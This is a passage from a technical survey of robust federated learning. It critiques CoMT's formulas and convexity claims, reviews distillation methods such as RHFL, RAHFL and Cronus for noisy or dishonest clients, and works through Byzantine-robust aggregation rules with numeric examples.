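The ridge formula in both papers differs from the one above only in that it squares each client's weighted sum separately and then adds the squares, which leaves out the products between different clients' data. Those products make the clients solve one shared problem. For the five clients in the last example, without trusted instances, the printed formula gives each client its own model of 0.5 and adds them up to 2.5, when the right answer is 0.83. According to Jaggi and colleagues, the products vanish only if the data on different machines are orthogonal, meaning that no example on one machine overlaps with any on another.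 Han and Zhang's general formula and their logistic version include the products, so the omission may be a misprint. But the printed algorithm also omits them, because each client compares only its own contribution with the whole model.

### One round of CoMT

The algorithm keeps two copies of the model. One, $\tau$, comes from the altered training data, and the other, $\tilde\theta$, comes from fitting the trusted instances. A third vector, $u$, adds up the differences between the two copies and puts growing pressure on the clients to close the gap. This technique is known as the alternating direction method of multipliers, or ADMM. All weights, changes and vectors start at zero. Each round then has four steps:

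1. Every client works out new weights $\alpha$ and changes $\beta$ for its own examples, taking into account its training terms, the penalties and the distance from $\tilde\theta + u$. It applies a fraction $1/K$ of the result.
2. Every client multiplies its altered examples by their weights and sends the sum to the server. The server adds these vectors to get $\tau$ and broadcasts it.
3. Every client looks for a change to $\tilde\theta$ that fits its own trusted instances better without moving far from $\tau - u$, and sends this change to the server.
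4. The server averages the changes, updates $\tilde\theta$, adds $\tilde\theta - \tau$ to $u$, and broadcasts both vectors.

If the trusted instances require a value of 0.9 and the training data still give 0.5, $u$ rises by 0.4, which gives the clients a stronger incentive in the next round to choose weights and changes that raise $\tau$.

Han and Zhang's 2019 experiments took about 2,500 rounds on CPUSMALL and 1,200 on IJCNN. After the last round, the clients discard examples with very small weights, and the server adds up the contributions of the rest to form the final model.

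### A repair with six labels

A much simpler version shows the effect of the penalty on changes. Two clients each hold three examples with $x = 1$, labelled −1, −1 and +1. A trusted instance shows that the right label is +1. The plain fit is the average of the six labels, $-1/3$.

Let the clients change each label by $\delta_i$, and let the model $w$ be the average of the altered labels. They minimise

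$$\lambda_t (w - 1)^2 + \lambda_Z \sum_{i=1}^{6} \delta_i^2$$

All six labels affect the average equally, so the squared penalty makes every label move by the same amount:

$$\delta = \frac{4}{3} \cdot \frac{\lambda_t}{\lambda_t + 6 \lambda_Z}$$

With $\lambda_Z = 0.1$, the results are as follows:

| | Before repair | $\lambda_t = 1$ | $\lambda_t = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four wrong labels | −1 | −0.17 | 0.26 |
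| Two right labels | +1 | 1.83 | 2.26 |
| Model $w$ | −0.33 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

The model improves a great deal, but the data do not become correct, because the wrong labels move only part of the way to +1 and the right labels move away from it. A true repair would change only the four wrong labels, by 2 each, for a total squared change of 16. Moving all six labels by $4/3$ gives the same model with a total squared change of only 10.7. DUTI's penalty on absolute changes would be the same for both, and its requirement that altered labels agree with one another would then favour the true repair.

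In the example, the model reaches a higher value when the clients cooperate. Suppose only the first client has the trusted instance and $\lambda_t = 1$. If it repairs its data alone, its average label rises to 0.69. The second client's average stays at −0.33, so a model trained on both has a value of 0.18. When the two clients solve the problem together, the second client's labels change too, and the model's value is 0.50.

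This version leaves out the weights, the ridge penalty and the changes to features, so it illustrates only one part of CoMT. The repairs behave differently in the full formula, and in one respect worse.

### Is the problem convex?

Han and Zhang state in both papers that their objective is convex, and conclude that gradient descent is guaranteed to converge fast. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Such a function has no separate valleys, so gradient descent, which keeps moving downhill, cannot end up in the wrong one.

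The dual of ridge regression is convex when the data are fixed. CoMT changes the data as well, so its objective contains the square of a product of two unknowns. With one example and one feature, that term is $(z\alpha)^2$, where $z$ is the altered feature and $\alpha$ is the dual variable. The term is 0 at both $z = 2, \alpha = 0$ and $z = 0, \alpha = 2$, but it is 1 at their midpoint, $z = 1, \alpha = 1$. A convex function would be at most 0 there, so the term is not convex.

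The penalties cannot make the whole objective convex, however large $\lambda_Z$ is, because they grow at most with the square of $z$ or $\alpha$, while the product term grows with the fourth power when both increase together. Neither paper contains this check, but it follows directly from their formula.

The product term is convex in each of $z$ and $\alpha$ when the other is fixed. This weaker property is called biconvexity, and *Disciplined Biconvex Programming* (Zhu and Boedecker, 2025) illustrates it with the same function, $x^2y^2$. The usual approach is to solve for one set of unknowns at a time. In general, this guarantees only a point where changing either set alone cannot lower the objective, and such a point may not even be a local minimum.

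For instance, the cost $(z\alpha - 1)^2 + 0.1(z^2 + \alpha^2)$ is 1 at $z = \alpha = 0$, and changing either number alone increases it. Changing both to 1 reduces it to 0.2. CoMT is less likely to get stuck in this particular way, because its penalty pulls features towards their recorded values rather than towards zero, but it has no general protection against getting stuck at such points.

DUTI avoids this difficulty when it uses kernel ridge regression, a form of ridge regression that can fit curves. Zhang and colleagues show that the label-repair problem is then convex and has a unique solution. The features are fixed, so the model depends linearly on the labels. CoMT gains more freedom by changing features, but it loses this guarantee. It also loses the convergence guarantee of CoCoA, which Jaggi and colleagues proved for fixed data.

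In practice, Han and Zhang's objective leveled off in the runs they plotted, and their 2020 scores varied by less than about 0.01 when they repeated the experiments with fresh noise. Zhu and Boedecker also note that solutions of this kind are often good enough. But every run started from zeros, so the experiments do not show whether other starting points would have produced better or worse models.

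### Which examples the weights remove

Han and Zhang treat the examples with large weights as an informative subset and discard the others. Neither paper examines whether this removes corrupted data, but the answer can be worked out from the formula.

In ordinary ridge regression, the best weight of an example is exactly its residual, the difference between its label and the model's prediction:

$$\alpha_i = y_i - w \cdot x_i$$

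Small weights therefore belong to examples that the model already fits well. Suykens, De Brabanter and colleagues (2002), in *Weighted least squares support vector machines*, obtained the same relation, up to a constant, for a closely related method. They discarded examples with small weights to make the model more compact, but made it robust by reducing the influence of examples with large errors. An example kept its full influence if its error was within about 2.5 standard deviations, and lost nearly all of it beyond 3. De Kruif and de Vries (2003), in *Pruning Error Minimization in Least Squares Support Vector Machines*, also describe pruning in these models as leaving out data with small errors.

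CoMT's penalty $\lambda_\alpha$ has a similar effect. *Large-scale Linear Support Vector Regression* (Ho and Lin, 2012) shows that adding such a penalty to this kind of dual problem amounts to ignoring errors below a fixed size. Without trusted instances, an example gets a weight of zero if the model predicts its label to within $\lambda_\alpha$. In logistic regression, the weight is the probability that the model assigns to the opposite label, so examples whose labels the model predicts confidently again get small weights.

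The problem is clearest when errors are isolated. With six examples at $x = 1$, five labelled +1 and one wrongly labelled −1, and $\lambda_w = 1$, the model is 0.57. The right labels have weights of 0.43 and the wrong one has a weight of −1.57, so a rule that discards weights of small magnitude would discard the right labels first. If four of the six labels are wrong, as in the two-client example, the model is −0.29, the wrong labels have weights of −0.71 and the right ones have weights of 1.29. The rule would then discard the wrong labels first, but only because they are in the majority.

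Trusted instances change the weights to

$$\alpha_i = y_i - w \cdot x_i + v \cdot x_i, \qquad v = \frac{2\lambda_t}{\lambda_w} \sum_j (\tilde y_j - w \cdot \tilde x_j)\, \tilde x_j$$

if the data stay as they are and $\lambda_\alpha$ is zero. The vector $v$ points in the direction that would correct the model's errors on the trusted instances. The extra term depends on an example's features but not on its label, so it shifts right and wrong labels alike when their features match. For the four wrong and two right labels, a trusted instance with $\lambda_t = 10$ moves the model from −0.29 to 0.93. Every weight rises by the same 0.20, to −0.51 for the wrong labels and 1.49 for the right ones. None comes near the threshold of 0.0001 that Han and Zhang used.

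In the IJCNN test with 80 per cent of the labels selected for flipping, CoMT kept 70 per cent of the examples. At most 20 of every 100 examples were clean, so at least 50 of the 70 that CoMT kept had been selected for flipping. In the tests with corrupted features, every training example had added noise, so there were no clean ones to select. CoMT's high scores in these tests must therefore come from something other than removing corrupted data.

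### Which way the repairs go

That source could be the changes to the data, but the dual form favours changes that make the data harder to fit. At the best weights, the first three terms of the formula equal the negative of the training objective, so minimising them over the data as well as the weights increases that objective.

A repair should narrow the gap between a label and the model's prediction, but the 2020 formula can widen it. Let $x = 1$, $y = 2$ and $\lambda_w = 1$, with no trusted instances. The trained model has weight 1 and predicts 1, so the label is 1 above the prediction. If the clients may change the label, with $\lambda_Z = 1$, the formula raises the label to 2.67 and the prediction rises only to 1.33, so the gap grows to 1.33. If $\lambda_Z$ is below one half and there are more examples than features, the version with label changes has no minimum, because ever larger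 weights and label changes keep lowering the objective.

Trusted instances correct the model but don't necessarily correct the labels. For the four wrong and two right labels, with $\lambda_t = 10$ and $\lambda_Z = 1$, the formula gives a model of 0.93, close to the true value of 1. But it moves the wrong labels from −1 to −1.59 and the right ones from 1 to 2.41, both farther from 1.

The printed algorithm changes only features, which rules out the runaway label changes but brings another restriction. At a solution, the change to an example is

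$$\beta_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{2\lambda_Z} (v - w)$$

Every example moves along the same line, and examples whose weights have opposite signs move in opposite directions. To correct a sensor that always reads eight degrees high, a client would have to move all its examples in the same direction by the same amount. In the version that omits the products between clients, each client has its own line, but its examples still move in opposite directions when their weights have opposite signs.

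Han and Zhang say they aim for accurate predictions and do not try to recover the original data. The size of their changes is consistent with this. On the four datasets, the average change was 21 to 24 per cent of the size of the data. In the feature tests, the true values were at most 1, so a client whose readings are all 2.5 too high has recorded values of at most 3.5. Undoing that error would take a change of about 70 per cent or more.

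What remains is the direct effect of the trusted instances on the model. If there are no changes to the data, $\lambda_\alpha$ is zero and $\lambda_w$ is small compared with the amount of data, CoMT's solution is close to the model that minimises

$$\frac{1}{2} \|w - w_{\text{plain}}\|^2 + \frac{\lambda_t}{\lambda_w} \sum_j (w \cdot \tilde x_j - \tilde y_j)^2$$

where $w_{\text{plain}}$ is the ordinary model trained on the corrupted data. In other words, CoMT starts from the flawed model and corrects it just enough to agree with the trusted instances. This is a sensible use of a few verified examples, since the flawed model may still be right about directions that they do not cover. It is also far simpler than repairing data. A version of CoMT without any repairs scored nearly as well as the full method in the 2019 tests on artificial data, which fits this explanation. If Han and Zhang's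 code differs from the printed formulas, however, the repairs may have contributed more.

### Speed and the kinds of model it can train

CoMT's clearest advantage over DUTI is speed. Han and Zhang timed both methods on the most heavily corrupted features they tested, with trusted instances equal to 0.1 per cent of each dataset. Each of the five clients ran DUTI separately on its own data.

| Dataset | Examples | CoMT | DUTI |
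|---|---|---|---|
| ABALONE | 4,177 | 35 seconds | 46 seconds |
| CPUSMALL | 8,192 | 46 seconds | 227 seconds |
| IJCNN | 49,990 | 264 seconds | over 1,000 seconds |
| SUSY | 50,000 | 360 seconds | over 1,000 seconds |

DUTI slows down as the data grows because each client has to invert a matrix with one row and one column for each of its examples. Doubling the data makes this about eight times as much work. Federated training also cannot begin until the slowest client has finished. CoMT's running time grew roughly in proportion to the amount of data. On artificial regression data, it took 36 seconds with 50,000 examples and 384 seconds with 500,000.

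According to the 2019 paper, CoMT takes less than 25 per cent of DUTI's running time. The paper's tables show 12 to 16 per cent for regression, but 29 to 39 per cent for classification with flipped labels.

All these runs took place on a single server with one processor core for each client, so they provide little evidence about delays on a real network. Each round requires two exchanges between the clients and the server. At a tenth of a second per exchange, the 2,500 rounds on CPUSMALL would add more than eight minutes to a calculation that took 45 seconds. Training on phones would take even longer, because phones are often unavailable.

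Han and Zhang applied CoMT only to ridge regression and logistic regression. Both are linear models, which multiply each feature by a number and add up the results. The method requires a linear model because only for such models is the trained model a weighted sum of training examples, with each client able to compute its part of the sum from its own data. They suggest extending the method to curved relationships by using random Fourier features, which replace the original measurements with the values of many randomly chosen waves, and fitting a linear model to those values. They did not test this extension. A change to one of the new features also need not correspond to any possible change in the original measurements.

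Both papers leave neural networks to future work. The models in the experiments had 8 to 22 features. A neural network for images or text can have millions of parameters, and it has no comparable dual form. A client could still test a neural network on trusted instances, but it would need another way to turn the errors into corrections.

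## Clients that teach one another through their predictions

CoMT's clients exchange vectors that add up to one model, which restricts the method to linear models. Clients with neural networks can instead teach one another by comparing their predictions on a common set of examples, and each client adjusts its model to agree more closely with the others. This is a form of knowledge distillation, in which a model learns from another model's predictions instead of from recorded labels.

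### One round of distillation

A typical method is RHFL (Robust Heterogeneous Federated Learning), which Fang and Ye (2022) introduced in *Robust Federated Learning with Noisy and Heterogeneous Clients*. Each client has private labelled examples, and all clients can see a public set of examples, which needs no labels. The clients first train alone. Each round then has three steps:

1. Every client runs its model on the public examples and shares its predictions, which give a probability for each class.
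2. Every client adjusts its model to bring its own predictions closer to those of the others.
3. Every client trains on its private examples again, so that its model keeps what it learned from them.

In the second step, client $k$ minimises

$$\frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \ne k} \sum_{x} \text{KL}\big(p_j(x) \,\|\, p_k(x)\big), \qquad \text{KL}(p \,\|\, r) = \sum_c p_c \log \frac{p_c}{r_c}$$

where $p_k(x)$ is client $k$'s prediction for the public example $x$ and $c$ runs over the classes. The KL divergence is zero when two predictions are identical and grows as they move apart. If one client gives a picture a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and a second client gives 0.6 and 0.4, the second client's loss for that picture is 0.23.

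Only part of each KL term depends on client $k$'s own model, and the sum of these parts compares that model's predictions with the average of the other clients' predictions. If three other clients give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, they therefore pull client $k$ towards 0.6. Plain distillation averages the clients' predictions, much as Federated Averaging averages their parameters.

Because clients share only predictions, they can use different networks. Fang and Ye's four clients used ResNet10, ResNet12, ShuffleNet and MobileNetV2. Each client keeps its own model and leaves its examples unchanged, whereas CoMT's clients all fit one model and alter their examples to improve it. The public examples take the place of CoMT's trusted instances, and they can be quite different from the private ones. Fang and Ye's clients learned to sort CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes, but compared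 their predictions on 5,000 pictures from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. Each client shared 50,000 numbers per round, far fewer than the millions of parameters in a large network.

### When the teachers have wrong labels

With correct labels, sharing predictions raised the average accuracy of Fang and Ye's four clients from 77.5 to 79.5 per cent. They then flipped 20 per cent of the labels in the training data and added RHFL's components one at a time:

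| Average accuracy (%) | Pair flipping | Symmetric flipping |
|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 68.9 | 67.8 |
| Sharing predictions | 66.5 | 66.3 |
| Noise-tolerant loss, no sharing | 69.3 | 69.6 |
| Sharing and noise-tolerant loss | 71.0 | 73.4 |
| The same, with client weights | 73.3 | 73.3 |

Sharing predictions did harm on its own, because the clients passed on what they had learned from wrong labels, but it helped when combined with a loss function that tolerates wrong labels.

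The usual loss is $-\log r$, where $r$ is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. It pulls the model towards that label with strength $1 - r$, so the pull is strongest when the model rates the label as very unlikely. RHFL gives this loss a weight of only 0.1 and adds a reversed version, $-\sum_c r_c \log y_c$, which swaps the label $y$ and the prediction $r$. A label gives zero probability to every class but one, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a program must replace it with a fixed number $-A$. The reversed loss is then $A(1 - r)$, and its pull is $A\,r(1 - r)$. At $r = 0.01$, the usual loss pulls with 99 per cent of its full strength, while the reversed loss has a pull of only about $0.01A$. Wrong labels therefore have little effect on the model when they contradict what it has already learned.

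RHFL also scores the quality of each client's data and uses the scores to set the clients' weights. A client's score is the inverse of its average loss on its own labels, multiplied by how much that loss has fallen since the last round. The printed formula multiplies a client's whole distillation loss by its own weight, so a client with bad labels learns less from the others, but its influence on them doesn't change. Fang and Ye describe the opposite aim, so the weight probably belongs inside the sum over peers. The weighting has a mild effect in either position. With four clients and Fang and Ye's settings, every weight lies between 0.22 and 0.35 if no client's loss rises, compared with 0.25 for equal weighting.

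Zhu and Kaggie (2026), in *Federated Learning and Class Imbalances*, independently reproduced RHFL and its successor, RHFL+. Plain sharing did better in their experiments. With 10 or 20 per cent wrong labels of either kind, sharing alone raised accuracy by 1.1 to 3.7 points in three of the four settings and lowered it by 2.1 points in the other. RHFL's client weights added 0.6 points or less in three settings. In the fourth they appeared to add 5.9 points, but mainly because one of the four unweighted models had dropped to 61 per cent. The same model reached 81 per cent with twice as many wrong labels, so the drop looks like an accident of one training run. RHFL+'s more elaborate weighting formula did worse than RHFL's simpler one in three of the four settings.

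RHFL+ also comes closer to repairing data, because it trains each client on a mixture of the recorded label and the model's own prediction. The prediction's share grows during training but ends at about 9 per cent with Zhu and Kaggie's settings, so the recorded label always dominates. Zhu and Kaggie also tested ten clients with random shares of wrong labels between zero and 50 per cent, and the best sharing methods beat training alone by a little over two points.

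Distillation is not clearly more robust than averaging parameters. When Fang and Ye gave all four clients the same network and flipped 20 per cent of the labels symmetrically, Federated Averaging reached 74.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 70.5 for FedMD and 71.0 for FedDF, two earlier distillation methods, and 78.8 for RHFL. Clients could also use RHFL's noise-tolerant loss with Federated Averaging, so RHFL's lead of about four points may owe little to distillation. RHFL's clearer advantage is that it works when the clients' networks differ.

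### Learning only from better peers

Fang, Ye and Du (2025), in *Robust Asymmetric Heterogeneous Federated Learning with Corrupted Clients*, turned from wrong labels to damaged images. In their method, RAHFL, a client learns only from peers whose models are at least as accurate as its own:

$$\sum_{j \ne k} M_{kj} \sum_x \text{KL}\big(p_j(x) \,\|\, p_k(x)\big), \qquad M_{kj} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{acc}_j \ge \text{acc}_k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

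If three clients have accuracies of 80, 70 and 60 per cent, the third learns from both of the others, the second learns from the first, and the first learns from neither. The clients recompute these links as their accuracies change.

RAHFL also makes each client's own training more robust. The client creates distorted copies of its images by chaining up to three operations, such as rotation and contrast adjustment, and blending the results with the original. One loss term trains the model to give the same prediction for an image and its distorted copies. Another pulls together the model's internal representations of images in the same class. Heavily distorted copies can lose the features that identify their class, and using them directly in this second term brought little or no benefit. RAHFL therefore applies the term to lightly altered copies and trains the model so that the heavily distorted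 copies have a similar pattern of similarities to other images as the lightly altered ones.

The test used the same four networks, 10,000 private CIFAR-10 images per client and 5,000 public CIFAR-100 images. Fang and colleagues damaged none, half or all of the private images with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and simulated weather, at five levels of severity. The labels stayed correct. Average accuracy on clean test images was as follows:

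| Private images damaged | None | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 78.0 | 62.9 | 61.4 |
| Sharing with everyone | 78.6 | 60.1 | 60.7 |
| Learning only from better peers | 81.2 | 79.1 | 77.7 |
| Full RAHFL | 84.4 | 81.1 | 80.1 |
| Best competing method | 81.1 | 73.2 | 73.7 |

On damaged test images, full RAHFL scored between 77 and 78 per cent in all three cases, while clients that trained alone scored between 58 and 63. RAHFL was also compared with seven other methods for clients with different networks. One of these, RHFL, tolerates wrong labels but does not correct for bad features, and it did worse than training alone on clean test images when half or all of the training images were damaged.

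The benefit of choosing peers is surprisingly large, given that the rule only removes teachers and leaves the best client in any round with none. With half the images damaged, the rule raised the client that had been strongest on its own from 69 to 80 per cent, and the four clients' average exceeded what they achieved alone with undamaged images. The gain may arise because the ranking can change between rounds and a network can surpass its teachers, but Fang and colleagues do not trace its source. Independent tests of the rule would be valuable.

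Damaging every image is also a milder fault than Han and Zhang's shifted features and flipped labels, which can leave a model worse than no model at all. A blurred or foggy photograph with the right label still contains much of the information a model needs, which is why clients with only damaged images reached 61 per cent on their own.

RAHFL also needs labelled examples, because it ranks the clients by their accuracy on part of a labelled test set. These examples serve the same purpose as trusted instances, but Fang and colleagues list only the public data and the extra computation as limitations.

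### Robust averages of predictions

A server can combine all clients' predictions instead of choosing peers, using a rule that limits the influence of unusual predictions. Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2019) proposed this in *Cronus* as a defence against dishonest clients. Their clients first train alone, then send the server their predictions on public examples. The server returns one robust average per example, and each client trains on its private data and the public examples labelled with these averages.

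The rule is meant to detect coordinated manipulation. If many clients shift their predictions the same way, the predictions vary unusually widely in that direction. For each public example, the server finds the direction of greatest variation and discards the predictions farthest from the mean along it. It repeats this once, then averages the remaining predictions. The computation is practical because a prediction has only one entry per class, but it would be impractical for vectors with millions of parameters.

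On CIFAR-10, with 15 dishonest clients and 16 honest ones, the strongest attack that Chang and colleagues tried lowered Cronus's accuracy from 80.1 to 78.0 per cent. The protection reduces accuracy when every client is honest, a setting in which Federated Averaging reached 88.4 per cent. Clients that trained alone reached 66.8 per cent.

*On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta, 2024) explains why predictions are safer to average than parameters. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so no client can send an extreme value like the −50 that ruins an average of updates. The error that Byzantine clients cause in the server's gradient is at most proportional to their share of all clients. In a test with 20 clients, nine of which sent random labels, plain averaging scored 76.9 per cent on the image set CINIC-10, compared with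 80.2 per cent when all clients were honest.

Better-informed attackers do more damage. Suppose the honest clients' average prediction is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three classes, and the nine attackers put all their probability on the third. The overall average becomes 0.39, 0.11 and 0.51, making the third class the most probable. This attack reduced accuracy to 54.6 per cent with plain averaging, compared with 71.1 with Cronus's rule and 75.0 with the geometric median, another robust average. Accuracy was 77.4 per cent with Roux and colleagues' own defence, ExpGuard, which also takes account of each client's behaviour in earlier rounds. They tested only clients with similar data, which makes unusual predictions easier to recognise.

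### Robust federated inference

A federation can also skip joint training and combine the predictions of already trained models for each query. Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2025) studied this setting in *Robust Federated Inference*. They allowed up to $f$ of the $K$ clients to return arbitrary probabilities for each query.

A robust average can be very close to the honest one and still give the wrong answer. If the honest average is 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, a tiny error can turn it into 0.49, 0.50 and 0.01, and the second class wins. Dhasade and colleagues therefore consider the margin $m(x)$, the gap between the two highest probabilities in the average that all clients would give if none were faulty. They also measure the clients' disagreement $\sigma_x$, the standard deviation of their probabilities for the class on which they differ most. For the trimmed mean, which drops the highest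 and lowest values before averaging, they prove that faulty clients can change the answer only if

$$m(x) < 2\left(\sqrt{\frac{\kappa K}{K-f}} + \sqrt{\frac{f}{K-f}}\right)\sigma_x, \qquad \kappa = \frac{6f}{K-2f}\left(1 + \frac{f}{K-2f}\right)$$

With 17 clients, the answer is safe if the margin is at least 1.85 times the disagreement when one client is faulty, or 5.6 times when four are. Since a margin cannot exceed 1, the guarantee with four faulty clients covers only questions on which the disagreement is below 0.18, and honest clients with different data may often disagree more than that.

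Their own method, DeepSet-TM, replaces the fixed rule with a trained one. The server passes each client's prediction through the same small network, takes a trimmed mean of the results and passes that through a second small network, which produces the answer. During training, the server repeatedly picks up to $f$ clients at random, searches for the false predictions that would mislead the networks most, and trains the networks to answer correctly despite them. The order of the clients doesn't affect the result, so there are only 2,380 ways to choose four faulty clients out of 17, instead of 57,120 if order counted. In practice, a small random sample of these is enough.

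Dhasade and colleagues tested it with 17 clients, four of them faulty, on two image datasets and on AG-News, a set of news articles to sort by topic. The honest clients had different mixes of classes. The table gives accuracy under the worst of six attacks:

| Dataset | Plain average | Best robust average | DeepSet-TM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 24.6 | 27.8 | 48.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 39.3 | 44.9 | 49.6 |
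| AG-News | 54.9 | 55.3 | 77.5 |

In the worst case, the attackers knew the server's rule and searched for the most damaging predictions. The robust averages (the median, geometric median and trimmed mean) barely improved on the plain average in that case. Against weaker attacks, the methods' results were much closer, and the geometric median sometimes beat DeepSet-TM by up to about two points. CoPur, a 2022 method designed to reconstruct the uncorrupted outputs, fell almost to chance on CIFAR-10 under some attacks. It works with raw scores, which have no upper limit, so it lacks the protection that probabilities provide.

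The comparison between DeepSet-TM and robust averages is uneven because only DeepSet-TM learns from labelled data. Dhasade and colleagues set aside 10 per cent of the training data for the server, about ten times the proportion of trusted instances that Han and Zhang suggest.

### When peers share an error

The main objection to learning from peers is that it doesn't correct an error all the clients share, and can spread an error most of them share. Suppose five hospitals have scanners with the same defect, and all five models mistake a certain shadow for a tumour. Their predictions agree, so the distillation loss is zero and the exchange doesn't push any model towards the right answer. If only three hospitals have the defect, sharing predictions makes the other two models worse. Suppose the three faulty models give "tumour" a probability of 0.9 and the two sound ones give 0.1. The peers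 of each sound model then average 0.7, and its prediction moves towards that average.

Experiments with flipped labels give mixed evidence on how much this matters. Pair flipping gives all clients the same kind of error, so sharing should do more harm under it than under symmetric flipping. With 20 per cent of labels wrong, Fang and Ye found a loss of 2.4 points under pair flipping and 1.5 under symmetric flipping. Zhu and Kaggie found the reverse, a gain of 1.1 points under pair flipping and a loss of 2.1 under symmetric flipping. In both studies the right label was still the most common for every class, so neither tested the case the objection describes.

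Models that make different mistakes can filter out one another's errors. Co-teaching, which Bo Han and colleagues introduced in 2018 for training on a single noisy dataset, relies on this. It trains two networks at once, and each selects examples whose labels look clean and passes them to the other for training. This helps against scattered errors, but consistently wrong labels can look clean to both networks.

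Weighting clients by data quality has the same weakness, because RHFL's score measures how well a client's model fits its own labels. A clinic that always records doubtful scans as healthy has labels that are easy to fit, so it can get a high score.

RAHFL and DeepSet-TM avoid this circularity by using labelled examples from outside. But RAHFL uses them only to rank the clients. If all the models share an error, the least inaccurate one ranks first, learns from none of the others and passes the error on. CoMT uses its trusted instances to correct the model directly, so it can counter a shared error if those instances reveal it. Clients that use distillation could correct shared errors in a similar way by also training on the verified examples. Fang and colleagues did not include CoMT among the methods they compared with RAHFL.

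## The case for robust aggregation

CoMT, RAHFL and DeepSet-TM all need verified examples, which many federations don't have. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) therefore sets aside methods that rely on a clean dataset and studies servers that receive only the clients' updates. Robust aggregation suits such a server because it changes only the rule for combining updates.

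The same aggregation rule also works for a linear model with 22 parameters and a neural network with millions, because the server treats each update as a list of numbers. The rule doesn't depend on what went wrong, so it covers a miscalibrated sensor, a stalled process and an attacker who has seen every other update. Researchers have also proved how much damage faulty clients can do under such a rule, and how much damage no server could prevent. These advantages hold only while fewer than half of the clients are faulty.

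### Four rules and five updates

Suppose five clients send updates to a model with two parameters. Clients A, B and C have similar data and send (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2). Client D is a specialist hospital and sends (4, 4). These four are honest, and the ideal result is their average, (2, 2). Client E is faulty and sends (−8, −8), which moves the plain mean of all five updates to (0, 0).

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately. For the first parameter, the values are −8, 1, 1, 2 and 4, so the median is 1.

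The trimmed mean drops the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. With $f = 1$, it drops −8 and 4 and averages 1, 1 and 2.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. It has no general formula, as *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) notes, so a server has to approximate it iteratively.

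Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, scores each client's update by its total distance to the $K - f - 2$ nearest others, here the nearest two, and returns only the update with the lowest score. A lies at distance 1 from both B and C, so it scores 2. B and C score 2.4 each, D scores 7.2 and E scores 26.2, so Krum returns A. The original version squares the distances, which also selects A.

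| Rule | Result | Distance from (2, 2) | Result if E sends (−98, −98) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | (0, 0) | 2.83 | (−18, −18) |
| Coordinate-wise median | (1, 1) | 1.41 | (1, 1) |
| Trimmed mean | (1.33, 1.33) | 0.94 | (1.33, 1.33) |
| Geometric median | (1.21, 1.21) | 1.12 | (1.21, 1.21) |
| Krum | (1, 1) | 1.41 | (1, 1) |

Sending a more extreme value helps E only against the plain mean. But all four robust rules fall short of (2, 2), because they discount the specialist hospital's update along with the faulty client's. Multi-Krum, a variant of Krum, averages the $K - f$ updates with the lowest scores. Here those are the four honest updates, so it returns exactly (2, 2).

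### Limits on each client's pull

In centred clipping, the server takes the difference between each update and the previous round's result, shortens any difference longer than a set limit, and adds the average difference to the previous result. Suppose the previous result was (1, 1) and the limit is 2. A's difference is zero, and B's (1, 0) and C's (0, 1) are short enough to stay unchanged. D's difference of (3, 3) shrinks to (1.41, 1.41) and E's of (−9, −9) to (−1.41, −1.41), so these two cancel. The average difference is (0.2, 0.2) and the new result is (1.2, 1.2). No client can move the result by more than 2/5 in one round. This rule lost no accuracy in Karimireddy and colleagues' test on uneven digits.

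Robust Stochastic Aggregation (RSA) builds a similar limit into the training problem. Zuo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *H+*, summarise it as a penalty on differences between the clients' models and the server's. Each client $k$ keeps its own model $w_k$, the server keeps $w_0$, and together they minimise an objective such as

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big( \ell_k(w_k) + \lambda \, \| w_k - w_0 \|_1 \Big)$$

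where $\ell_k$ is client $k$'s error and the penalty adds up the absolute differences between parameters. An absolute value has the same slope near zero as far away. Each client therefore pulls each of the server's parameters up or down with the same strength, $\lambda$, however distant its own model is. If the five vectors above were the clients' models and the server stood at (1.5, 1.5), two clients would pull each parameter up and three would pull it down, so the server would take a small step down. With the clients' models held fixed, it would come to rest at the coordinate-wise median.

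The pull on the clients has the same limit, so the specialist hospital can keep its own model if the pull from its data exceeds $\lambda$. RSA's weakness is in its theory. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fixing by Mixing* that the analysis assumes strong convexity, a bowl-shaped error surface, which neural networks rarely have.

### Momentum and mixing

Clients usually compute their gradients from small random batches, so honest updates scatter even when the clients' data are alike, and a faulty client can hide in the scatter. Client momentum reduces it. Each client sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

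$$m_t = \beta \, m_{t-1} + (1 - \beta) \, g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the new gradient and $\beta$ sets how slowly old gradients fade from the average. With $\beta = 0.9$ and a slowly changing model, averaging cuts the variance from random batches to about a nineteenth. Suppose honest gradients average 1 with a standard deviation of 10. A client that sends −5 every round looks ordinary, since −5 is only 0.6 standard deviations below the average. With momentum, the honest clients' noise cancels over time and their standard deviation falls to 2.3. The steady −5 doesn't change, so it then lies 2.6 standard deviations below the average.

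Ruan and colleagues showed that without momentum, robust training keeps an error proportional to the batch noise, however long it runs. Momentum makes that part of the error fade as training goes on, but the part caused by differences between honest clients remains, because averaging over time does not make a specialist hospital's data resemble a general hospital's. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) extends the theory of robust client momentum to Muon, an optimiser that orthogonalises the momentum before each step, and its guarantees also allow for clients with different data.

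Mixing addresses those differences between clients. Allouah and colleagues' method, nearest-neighbour mixing, replaces each update with the average of its $K - f$ nearest updates, including itself, and then applies a rule such as the median. In the example, each update becomes an average of four. For A, B, C and D, the nearest four are the honest ones, so they all become (2, 2). E becomes (−1, −1), the average of itself, A, B and C. The median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum now all return (2, 2).

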